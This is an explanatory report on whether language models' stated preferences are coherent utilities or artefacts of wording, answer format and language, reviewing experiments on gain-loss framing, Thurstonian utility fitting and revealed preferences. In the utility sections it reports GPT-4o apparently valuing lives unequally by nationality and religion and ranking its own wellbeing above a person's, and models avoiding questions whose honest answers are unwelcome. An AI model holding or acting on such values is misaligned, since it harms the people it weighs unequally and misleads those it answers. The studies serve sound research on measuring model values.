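# Framing sensitivity in language-model preferences: differing beliefs or differing desires?

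## What does it mean to say that a language model prefers something?

Large language models learn from huge bodies of text to produce more text, and people now ask them to compare treatments, investments and policies. To study a model's preferences, researchers give it choices and look for a pattern in its answers. Each choice has a *frame*, which includes its wording, the order of the options, the answer format and the language. A model shows a *framing shift* when its expressed preference changes after a change in the frame alone, with the outcomes on offer kept the same.

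Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found a large framing effect. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that a reserve fund of $600,000 was at risk, and offered two responses. One kept part of the money for certain. The other was a gamble that would keep either all of it or none, with an unknown chance of success, plausibly between 10% and 50%. When the sure option read "$200,000 is preserved for certain", the model took it in all 90 runs. When the same option read "$400,000 is lost for certain", and the gamble was also described in terms of losses, the model took the sure option in 19 of 90 runs. Each run was a fresh conversation, and the researchers shuffled which option came first, so neither memory of earlier answers nor a habit of answering "A" explains the gap. In these runs the model could first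 open a few short information cards about the options, from the same set under both wordings. The effect also appeared without cards in the larger GPT-4.1, which chose the sure option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording, averaged over four topics.

The fund is an extreme case, and it comes from models that answer without a reasoning step. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on gambles and found that conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss framing, while reasoning models largely were not. Framing may affect advice differently. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5, the same probability either as the chance of a good outcome or as the chance of missing it. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Their advice moved to another category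 in 32.4% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Part of the large shift in the fund example may therefore come from a format with no middle answer.

### How researchers elicit a preference

That format is the *forced choice*, a question that makes the model pick one of two options and allows no neutral answer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that language models have coherent utilities, used it on a set of 500 outcomes, each a short sentence such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt presents two of these, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world. It asks which implied state the model would prefer and requests a single letter in reply.

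A single reply is weak evidence of a preference, because a language model draws each next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At a temperature of 1.0, which Mazeika and colleagues used, the same prompt can yield "A" on one run and "B" on the next. They therefore ran each prompt ten times with the two outcomes in one order and ten times with the order swapped, then pooled the counts. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse in nine runs of ten when the kayak is option A, and in five of ten when it is option B. It has then chosen the kayak in 14 of 20 runs, which gives a probability of 0.7. In this literature, "the model prefers x to y" usually means only that such a probability is above one half.

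Pooling the two orders hides the difference between a model that always answers "A" and one that picks each outcome half the time in both orders, because both score exactly 0.5. Picking an outcome also doesn't make it happen. Economists separate *stated* preferences, which people report when asked, from *revealed* preferences, which an observer infers from choices with consequences. Forced-choice prompts mostly collect stated preferences.

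### Preference, utility and credence

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, provides terms for describing these answers. A preference is a relation between outcomes. x ≻ y means that an agent prefers x to y, and x ∼ y means that it is indifferent between them. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, and *transitive* if x ≻ z whenever x ≻ y and y ≻ z. An agent that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak violates transitivity. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it had the item it started with and less money.

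If an agent's preferences over a list of outcomes are complete and transitive, we can assign each outcome a number, its *utility*, such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. So far the numbers show only the order of the outcomes, so 1, 2, 3 would work as well as 1, 10, 500.

Gambles ask for more, because what an agent should do then depends on how likely it takes each result to be. Its *credence* in a claim is its degree of belief, between 0 and 1. An agent with credence c that a gamble will succeed gives it the expected utility

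c × U(success) + (1 − c) × U(failure),

and standard theory has the agent pick the option with the highest expected utility. Distances between utilities now matter, though the zero and the unit remain a free choice. For the reserve fund, set the utility of keeping nothing at 0 and of keeping everything at 1, and call the utility of keeping $200,000 u. The gamble is then worth c and the sure option is worth u, so the agent should gamble if c is greater than u and play safe if it is smaller. Someone who values every dollar equally has u = 1/3.

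### Equivalent descriptions

Unlike these conditions, *invariance* concerns wording. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman define it as the principle that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. They ranked the assumptions behind expected utility theory by how hard each is to give up. Many theorists had rejected some of the others, but everyone accepted invariance, so completely that most formal models assume it without listing it as an axiom.

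People still violate it. The standard demonstration is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In the problem, the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and the respondent must choose between two programs.

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble |
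|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 respondents) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 probability that 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 respondents) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 die: 78% |

Both programs save 200 people on average. It is defensible to prefer either one or to be indifferent, but not to prefer one under the first wording and the other under the second. Strictly speaking, no student did this, because each saw only one wording; the majority preference reversed between the two groups. The comparison is more direct with a language model because the same network answers both versions. On Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenario, which has the same structure, GPT-4o-mini with cards chose the sure program in 88 of 90 runs when 200 people "are saved" and in 40 of 90 when 400 "will die".

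An agent can meet every other condition and still lack *cross-frame coherence*, which requires the preferences from different frames to fit the same ranking. For example, it might rank 500 outcomes without a cycle when asked in English, and rank them in a different order, also without a cycle, when asked in French. This agent has *within-frame coherence*, meaning that the preferences elicited in one frame fit a single ranking. Evidence of within-frame coherence is therefore not enough to show that an agent's preferences are coherent across frames.

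Tversky and Kahneman limit the principle to descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, regard as describing the same problem, so whether it applies depends partly on what the decision maker believes. Chandramouli and Gernand concede that their two outbreak wordings may not read as exact complements, because one mentions only the people saved and the other states that 400 will die. A reader who took "200 people are saved" to leave the fate of the rest open would be facing two different choices.

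### Belief, desire and action

We ordinarily explain behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. Janet walks to the fridge because she wants a mango and believes there is one inside. If she believed the mangoes were at the shop, she would go there instead. If she wanted tea rather than a mango, her belief about what is in the fridge would give her no reason to walk to it. Expected utility theory is a numerical version of this kind of explanation, with credences for beliefs and utilities for desires.

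The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), ties it to action. In Robert Stalnaker's version, from his 1984 book *Inquiry* and quoted in the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs matters because people sometimes act on false ones. A man who spoons salt into his tea, thinking it is sugar, reliably makes salty tea, but he wants sweet tea, since that is what his action would produce if he were right about the jar.

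The account has well-known difficulties. Without the clause about beliefs, it would imply that a woman who stutters wants to stutter, since she tends to do it. The philosopher Graham Oddie raises a harder case for Stalnaker's version. A demon plants a chip in a man's brain that makes him switch on any radio within reach that he believes he can switch on. He has the kind of disposition that the account counts as a desire, yet it is odd to say that he wants the radios on. Training might well give a language model dispositions of that kind, so the action-based account may attribute desires to it that a stricter theory would not. Forced choices raise another problem, because typing "A" does nothing to bring about outcome A. On Stalnaker's account, the letter is evidence of a desire only to the extent that the model would also act to bring about that outcome when its action made a difference.

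This report does not assume that language models are conscious. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), point to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On that view, a system can have beliefs and desires without feeling anything. Some philosophers disagree, including Galen Strawson, who holds that desire requires consciousness. Readers who agree with Strawson can treat "belief" and "desire" as labels for two roles in producing a choice, one that tracks how things are and one that ranks how they might be. They can still ask which of the two varies with the wording.

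### Three explanations of a framing shift

In the earlier example of GPT-4o-mini and the reserve fund, an agent should gamble if its credence c in success exceeds u, the utility of keeping $200,000.

*The beliefs differ.* The model values the money the same way under both framings, say with u = 1/3. Its credence that the gamble will succeed is 0.2 under "preserved" and 0.45 under "lost". Both credences fall within the stated range of 10% to 50%, but they lead to different choices. The beliefs could also differ about the sure option, if "$200,000 is preserved" left open whether more might survive.

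*The desires differ.* Here the credence stays at 0.3 under both wordings, but the value of the sure outcome, u, is 0.5 when the model reads of money preserved and 0.2 when it reads of money lost. The model has the facts right each time but ranks the same two options in opposite ways. Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's own account of the human pattern, is close to this explanation. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 lives then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure program, while 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. On this account the wording changes the values and leaves the probabilities alone. But it changes the values by changing how a person conceives of the outcome,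 and that conception looks rather like a belief, so the human case is harder to classify than the numerical example above.

*Only the answering differs.* The model's credences and utilities, if it has any, are the same under both wordings, and the wording affects the reply in some other way. One possibility is *response bias*, a tendency to give a certain answer, such as "A", whatever option it stands for. Shuffling the options rules that out in the fund example. The disease problem, however, is among the most widely published examples in psychology, and a model trained on many discussions of it might reproduce the usual human answer to each version without weighing the options. Chandramouli and Gernand raise the possibility that a familiar pattern from training data influenced the answers to their outbreak scenario, but they did not test it.

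How to repair the model depends on whether the wording changes what it believes, what it wants, or only how it answers. If the wording changes what the model believes, telling it that preserving $200,000 means losing $400,000, and stating the gamble's exact chances, should remove the shift. If the wording changes what the model wants, the same information would not remove the shift, because no fact was missing, and a developer would have to change the ranking itself. If the wording changes only how the model answers, a better way of asking may be enough.

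Chandramouli and Gernand's cards nearly test the first remedy, since one card describes the sure option by what it keeps and another by what it loses. When GPT-4o-mini could open four cards, it opened both of these in at least 81% of runs. Across all versions of the scenarios, it still chose the sure option 58 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording, even though most of the cards counted against the gamble. The effect persisted when the model had usually seen both descriptions, which is evidence against simple ignorance. But a model can also have information without using it to choose, and in that case the fault would still lie with its beliefs.

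## What is the evidence that language models have coherent utilities?

Most of the evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who had 23 language models compare pairs drawn from their 500 outcomes. Eighteen of the models were open-source and varied widely in size, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running all 124,750 possible pairs 20 times each would have taken about 2.5 million prompts per model, so the researchers sampled pairs instead. They began with random pairs, estimated a utility for every outcome, and then kept adding pairs whose estimates were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.

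### From choices to utilities

If a model picks the kayak over the horse in 14 runs of 20, one fixed utility for each outcome can't express how strongly it leans. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a *Thurstonian model*, a statistical model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome varies from run to run. On each run, the utility of x comes from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the utility of y comes from a bell curve of its own, and the language model picks whichever is higher. The difference between the two utilities then also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of picking x is the probability that this difference is above zero:

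P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, that lies below z.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, the horse has a mean of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 0.6 and the variances add up to 1, so the probability of picking the kayak is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73, which is 14 or 15 runs in 20. If each variance were 2.0, the same difference in means would give a probability of Φ(0.3), or about 0.62.

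Under this formula, the language model chooses x over y more than half the time exactly when μ(x) is larger than μ(y). The means form a single ranking, so they cannot reproduce a cycle of preferences. If a language model preferred the kayak to the horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak, the fitted utilities would mispredict at least one of the three preferences. This is why Mazeika and colleagues treat a good fit as a sign of coherence.

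### Cycles and fit

They drew sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The rate fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects that served as the measure of capability. Larger models also picked the same outcome more consistently across runs and across orderings of the options, and their fitted utilities predicted test comparisons more accurately.

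A short program that always picks the sentence that comes first alphabetically would never make choices that form a cycle, and a Thurstonian model would predict its choices almost perfectly, even though the program has no desires. Few cycles and a good fit show that something in a language model puts the 500 sentences in a consistent order, but they don't show what that order reflects.

They also don't show that a model has only one ranking. Suppose a model ranks x above y above z in 60% of runs and reverses that ranking in the other 40%. Over many runs, x beats y, y beats z, and x beats z, each 60% of the time. There is no cycle, and utilities of 3 for x, 2 for y and 1 for z predict the winner of every pair. Mazeika and colleagues scored accuracy by the winner alone, so this model would get a perfect score despite having two opposite rankings.

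The decisiveness of the large models is evidence against a random mixture of that kind. But the main experiments used one wording, so they do not rule out a second ranking that appears only under another. In an appendix, the researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with other wordings and languages and found that the resulting utilities were highly correlated.

### Gambles, activations and open-ended answers

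The alphabet program would fail some of the other tests. Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and estimated each gamble's utility from the model's choices. They then compared this estimate with the gamble's expected utility. If $0 has a utility of −1 and $100 has a utility of 0.6, the gamble's utility should be −0.2. The average gap between the estimated and expected utilities shrank as models became more capable.

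The fitting method does not guarantee this result. A Thurstonian model places two outcomes far apart if the language model picks one of them nearly every time. Those distances need not be the right ones for valuing gambles, but in capable language models they come close. The pattern also held for uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. The alphabet program would fail both tests, because the spelling of a gamble is unrelated to its odds.

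A system could appear to have coherent utilities just by rating how welcome each piece of news would be to a typical person, using what it has learned from human writing. It would rate a 50% chance of $100 between $100 and nothing. It would also do well on another of the paper's tests, which measured whether models value some situations as means to others. The test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations, two endings, and a probability of reaching each ending from each start. The larger the model, the more closely the utilities of the starting situations tended to match the value of the endings they were likely to lead to. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made a promotion less likely, the match broke down. They take this as evidence that models value some things as means to an end. But people approve of both hard work and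 promotions, so ratings of how welcome the news is would show the same pattern.

The researchers also trained *linear probes* on the models' internal activations. A linear probe predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations. These probes were trained to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations a model produced while reading that outcome alone. In the largest models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. So the information behind the ranking is present before the model compares two options or has to answer "A" or "B", which makes it unlikely that the ranking is a by-product of the answer format. However, a probe doesn't show that the model uses this information, and the activations might encode how welcome each outcome would be to people in general.

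Open-ended questions come closer to ordinary use. One asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest utility, as fitted from their forced choices, just over 60% of the time, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so 36.6% of the time. With ten options, random answers would match 10% of the time, so the fitted utilities carry over, though imperfectly, to a format where options aren't paired or labelled with letters. Some of the misses may be near-ties, since the score counts any answer except the top-ranked option as a miss.

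### Orderly preferences that change

The paper contains two further results that bear on whether orderly choices come from a single, stable set of desires. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fit *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a sum falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Economists have long known that this pattern leads to reversals of preference. For example, if the value of a sum after n months is the sum divided by 1 + 0.1n, then $1,500 in six months is worth about $940 today, and the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by two more years, the $1,500 is worth about $375 today and the $1,000 about $294, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the two years are up, it will want the $1,000 instead, so its rankings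 on the two dates conflict even though each is coherent by itself. Because the experiment always offered the $1,000 immediately, it did not test whether GPT-4o makes this reversal.

Mazeika and colleagues also had a language model answer the same kind of question after an opening line such as "You are Joe Biden", and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One model can therefore produce very different rankings depending on the character it is told to play. Its ranking without such a line might be its own, or it might be that of another character, the helpful assistant it was trained to play. The researchers also found that more capable models had utilities more similar to each other's, and suggest that overlapping training data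 is the cause. They interpret this as the emergence of shared values, but the similarity could also arise if more capable models were just better at judging what people find welcome.

### Models that have to do what they choose

All of these experiments collected stated preferences, because the outcomes the models chose never happened. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) attached a consequence to each choice. They gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then had to carry out the task it had picked.

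There were three sets of tasks. In the first, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, which was either dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. The second set had 200 questions, 180 of them from Quora. The third had 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of economically valuable work. In this third set, the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens, or word pieces, to save money, but the models were not told this before they chose.

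The models had clear preferences. When dull and creative jobs were matched for length of output, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of the dull job than of the creative one, and this difference grew with capability. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. A high rating on this feature cut the odds that a model would choose a question to about a sixth, other things being equal. Wang and colleagues argue that developers probably never intended to train an aversion to dull work, since they reward models for doing it.

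One experiment compared models' forced choices with what they wrote freely. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, had a language model compose 20 questions that would elicit similar texts, and mixed these with real questions. Nearly every model preferred the composed questions to all other types, often by a wide margin. A preference that appears in both free writing and forced choices is harder to attribute to the format. However, because a language model wrote these questions, the models may have favoured them for their style. The language model had been instructed to imitate the casual tone of Quora, but this may not have removed the difference.

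Models can favour an option because it is listed first or second, so both studies corrected for position. Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which cancels this bias. Wang and colleagues showed each pair of questions or professional tasks once, in random order, and estimated the bias with a *Bradley–Terry model*, a close relative of the Thurstonian one. In this model, the odds of choosing an option depend on the difference between the two options' scores, plus a constant for being listed first. The constant was often very large. For Llama 3.3 70B on the professional tasks, it meant odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option when the two tasks were equally attractive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option on the same tasks, by about 40 to 1. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

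Coherence again rose with capability. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's intelligence score and its rate of cycles was −0.67. But Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, without the correction for position. If a model always picked the first option, its choices would depend only on the random order of each pair, and about a quarter of all triplets would be cycles regardless of its preferences. When the researchers dropped the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the questions and −0.25 on the professional tasks. With the 13 remaining models, the correlation on the professional tasks is indistinguishable from zero.

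They nevertheless prefer the unfiltered figures, arguing that a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from a position bias or from conflicting utilities. That is right if the concern is whether someone could exploit the model through a series of trades, but it is less helpful for identifying the model's preferences. A weak model with a strong habit of picking the first option may have a consistent ranking of the tasks that the habit hides, and part of the apparent growth in coherence may come from that habit fading.

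### Are utility functions too easy to find?

A standing objection to this approach is that a utility function can be found for any system, so we learn nothing about a system by finding one. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else, then even a falling stone maximizes utility. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical paper on when we can attribute goals and beliefs to a system, shows that any deterministic pattern of behaviour can be represented as the uniquely optimal solution to some control problem, roughly a problem of choosing actions to achieve a goal.

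The recipe works because it assigns utilities after the system has acted, so it cannot predict what the system will do next. The best reply to the objection is that Mazeika and colleagues fixed the 500 outcomes in advance, gave each a single mean and variance, and used these 1,000 numbers to predict comparisons outside the data they had fitted. If the model's preferences had been random, the predictions would have been right about half the time.

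The result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four areas: policies, and lives saved among various religions, nationalities and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

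Successful prediction rules out the trivial recipe, but not the alphabet program, which is just as predictable. Similarly, the theorems behind utility theory show that an agent with orderly preferences chooses *as if* it maximized expected utility, but a further argument is needed to show that the utilities are among the causes of its choices. If they are, they should help predict behaviour outside the kind of question used to measure them. The museum question was a modest test of this, and two studies from 2026 went further.

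### Do the utilities carry over to other behaviour?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied medical decisions under uncertainty in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave a model facts about a patient and asked it for the probability that the patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferring would best explain the decisions. If the probability is p, diagnosing has an expected penalty of (1 − p) times the penalty for a false alarm, ruling out has an expected penalty of p times the penalty for a missed case, and deferring has a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. At p = 0.3, the expected penalties for diagnosing, ruling out and deferring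 are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so the model should defer. At p = 0.6, they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose.

The table shows the share of decisions that were optimal under three sets of costs: those the model reported when asked about its priorities, those fitted to its ordinary decisions, and those fitted to its decisions when the prompt also included the model's earlier probability estimate.

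| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs explain most decisions, but the objection that such a fit is easy to obtain has some force here. Yamin and colleagues computed these percentages on the same decisions they had used to fit the costs. In some of the medical settings, models also deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferring is enough to explain that. The costs that the models reported explained the decisions poorly throughout, so the models cannot reliably describe what produces their decisions.

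The last column is harder to reconcile with a fixed set of desires. Adding a probability to the prompt should affect only what the model believes, yet it substantially changed the fitted costs, and models acted as though the cost of deferring had risen. In a related test, the researchers supplied the true probabilities and tried to predict how much each model's decisions would improve. Predictions that held the costs fixed failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement, compared with 0.75 when the costs could change too.

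Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They asked each of seven models to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations) and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger utility gaps between the two outcomes did not change this result, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

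When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, the resulting text won 76.8% of the time, which suggests that the models hadn't already been doing their best and that the judges could tell good work from bad. Telling the model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods of measuring utilities do not find desires that motivate models in the way that comparable preferences motivate animals. They note that Slama and colleagues had earlier found that models' preferences predicted which donations the models advised and which requests they refused, but that the results for task performance were mixed or null.

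This conclusion depends on an assumption about belief, because what an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its desires. A model could want the lives saved and still write no better if it took the sponsor to be fictional or did not expect extra effort to affect the result. Another of the study's findings counts against this explanation. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, quality dropped, and the text won only 40.5% of comparisons with one written for no stated cause. The models evidently responded to what the sponsor would fund, though a trained reluctance to help with anything that sounds harmful could produce the same drop even if the models did not believe the money was real.

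## How far do stated preferences shift with wording, answer format and language?

Most of the evidence that a model keeps a single ranking across frames comes from robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues. They elicited utilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeatedly, changing how they asked each time. They translated the question and the outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They rephrased the question, so that "Which option do you prefer?" became "Which of these choices would you select?", and replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. In one test, they put the question at the end of a long software task, after unrelated code.

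For each kind of change, the resulting lists of utilities were highly correlated, on a scale where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means none. Randomly generated utilities, used as a baseline, showed no such agreement. So the ranking depends little on how the options are labelled, on punctuation or on the language of the question.

However, none of these changes redescribes the outcomes as classic framing experiments do. Tversky and Kahneman kept the question the same but described one outcome as either 200 people saved or 400 people dead, whereas Mazeika and colleagues changed "prefer" to "select" and left "You receive a kayak" as it was. Translation comes closer because it replaces every word of the description, but a good translator tries not to emphasize a different aspect of the outcome. Receiving a kayak has no obvious second description, unlike a fund that can be described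 as partly saved or partly lost. The checks also covered only two models, both from 2024.

### Reversed scales and cover letters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made changes that look just as trivial but got a much less reassuring result. They gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with the temperature set to 0. One question was how important religion is in your life, with four possible answers from "Very important" to "Not at all important". They listed the answers in both directions and asked for either the number of the chosen answer or its full text.

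Every model's answers changed significantly. The researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with how much people in 15 countries differ on the same questions. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the models' shifts were often larger. This makes it harder to claim that a model shares a particular country's values, which is the kind of claim the researchers set out to test. But 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, where neighbouring answers are 0.33 apart. Reversing the scale also changes every answer's position and number, so a habit of picking "2", or whatever comes first, could produce a shift without any change of opinion.

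In the second set of tests, the models made a decision instead of giving an opinion. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters from technology workers in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated 100 pairs of letters per dimension, and the researchers varied how they asked for the ratings. The table shows how much the average ratings moved. For changes with two versions, the effect is a comparison of the two averages, and for changes with three, it is the standard deviation of the averages.

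| What changed | Effect, from the least to the most affected dimension | Dimensions with p below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the letters side by side or one at a time | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| A scale of four, five or six points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or no reasons | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

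The biggest effects come from the changes that least resemble a change of frame. A model that writes out its reasons first has done more thinking before giving a number, so it would be odd to call the result the same judgement in a different format. The researchers picked the three roles expecting them to agree on what makes a good letter, but an applicant might reasonably like a letter that a hiring manager would not. Changing the number of points on the scale is the closest to a pure change of format, and its effects were small, though mostly too consistent to be chance.

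### Exchange rates between lives

Khan and colleagues also went back to the most uncomfortable finding in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika and colleagues had asked models to compare different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for that country. The logarithm means that going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. Two countries' curves give an exchange rate, which is the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as one life in the other. Suppose a is 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, ten American lives then have about the same utility as one Japanese life.

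Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly that rate for GPT-4o. They also found that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist's life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that GPT-4o might deny all this if asked outright, and that the rates show up only in an analysis of many choices together.

A ten-to-one exchange rate can come from a weak preference if the curves are shallow. If a were 0.1 instead of 1, a gap of 0.23 between the two countries would produce that rate. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore have extreme exchange rates even when nationality affects its choices only slightly.

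Khan and colleagues suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving the life of a person from one country with saving the life of a person from another. They ran every pair of the 11 countries from the original analysis in both orders, three times each, at the original temperature of 1.0. One version used a four-point scale from strongly preferring the first option to strongly preferring the second. The other added a midpoint, "No preference".

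On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others, much as in the original study. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of countries, so all 11 scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model largely constructs answers like these in response to how researchers ask, and that we should not read them as deep biases.

The result rules out the simplest reading of the exchange rates, which is that GPT-4o will rank nationalities whenever a prompt allows it. Still, there are good reasons to use forced choices.

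One reply is that any developer would want a model to answer "No preference" here, and most people would say the same in public whatever they felt. A neutral option lets a model give the acceptable answer without revealing any leaning. That leaning could still matter when someone has to choose, for instance if a hospital has one bed and two patients.

Indifference alone also can't explain the ranking on the four-point scale. If GPT-4o had broken ties at random, or by always taking the first option, every country would have got the same score once the researchers swapped the order. Something about the countries affected its answers, even if it was only a weak association that would never outweigh a real consideration.

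The most important reply is that the re-test always set one life against one life, while the exchange rates draw on comparisons between unequal numbers. Someone who values all lives equally will save ten Americans over one Japanese person with or without a neutral option, because there is no tie to break. Offering GPT-4o unequal numbers of lives together with a no-preference option could settle the matter, but Khan and colleagues did not run that experiment. They also scored countries by averaging the ratings rather than by fitting curves, so their ranking is evidence of a leaning under forced choice but doesn't check the rate of ten to one.

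The results from the two formats can be compatible, because an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes may still habitually pick one when forced to choose. But an agent with a real exchange rate of ten lives to one would not be indifferent between one life and another, so either the curves exaggerate GPT-4o's preference or the neutral answers fail to reflect it.

### General principles and particular cases

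Neutral answers also complicated *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which tested whether models act on the principles they endorse. Gu, Wang and Han wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to the models in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models concrete scenarios in which each option fitted one of the competing principles. If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4.

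The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it varied a lot by subject. GPT-4.1 deviated from its general answers by 0.203 on fairness and 0.617 on reciprocity. The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because an average of 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, although the prompts asked for one of two answers. In the concrete scenarios, its answers did favor one side, a pattern similar to GPT-4o's with the country pairs.

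It is hard to say how many of these deviations are framing shifts. GPT-4.1 agreed that one life may be sacrificed to save five, and it had a driverless car swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five. When swerving would kill two people, it let the car hit the five. The principle it agreed to doesn't cover sacrificing two people, and because the outcomes differed, a single detailed ranking of outcomes could give both answers.

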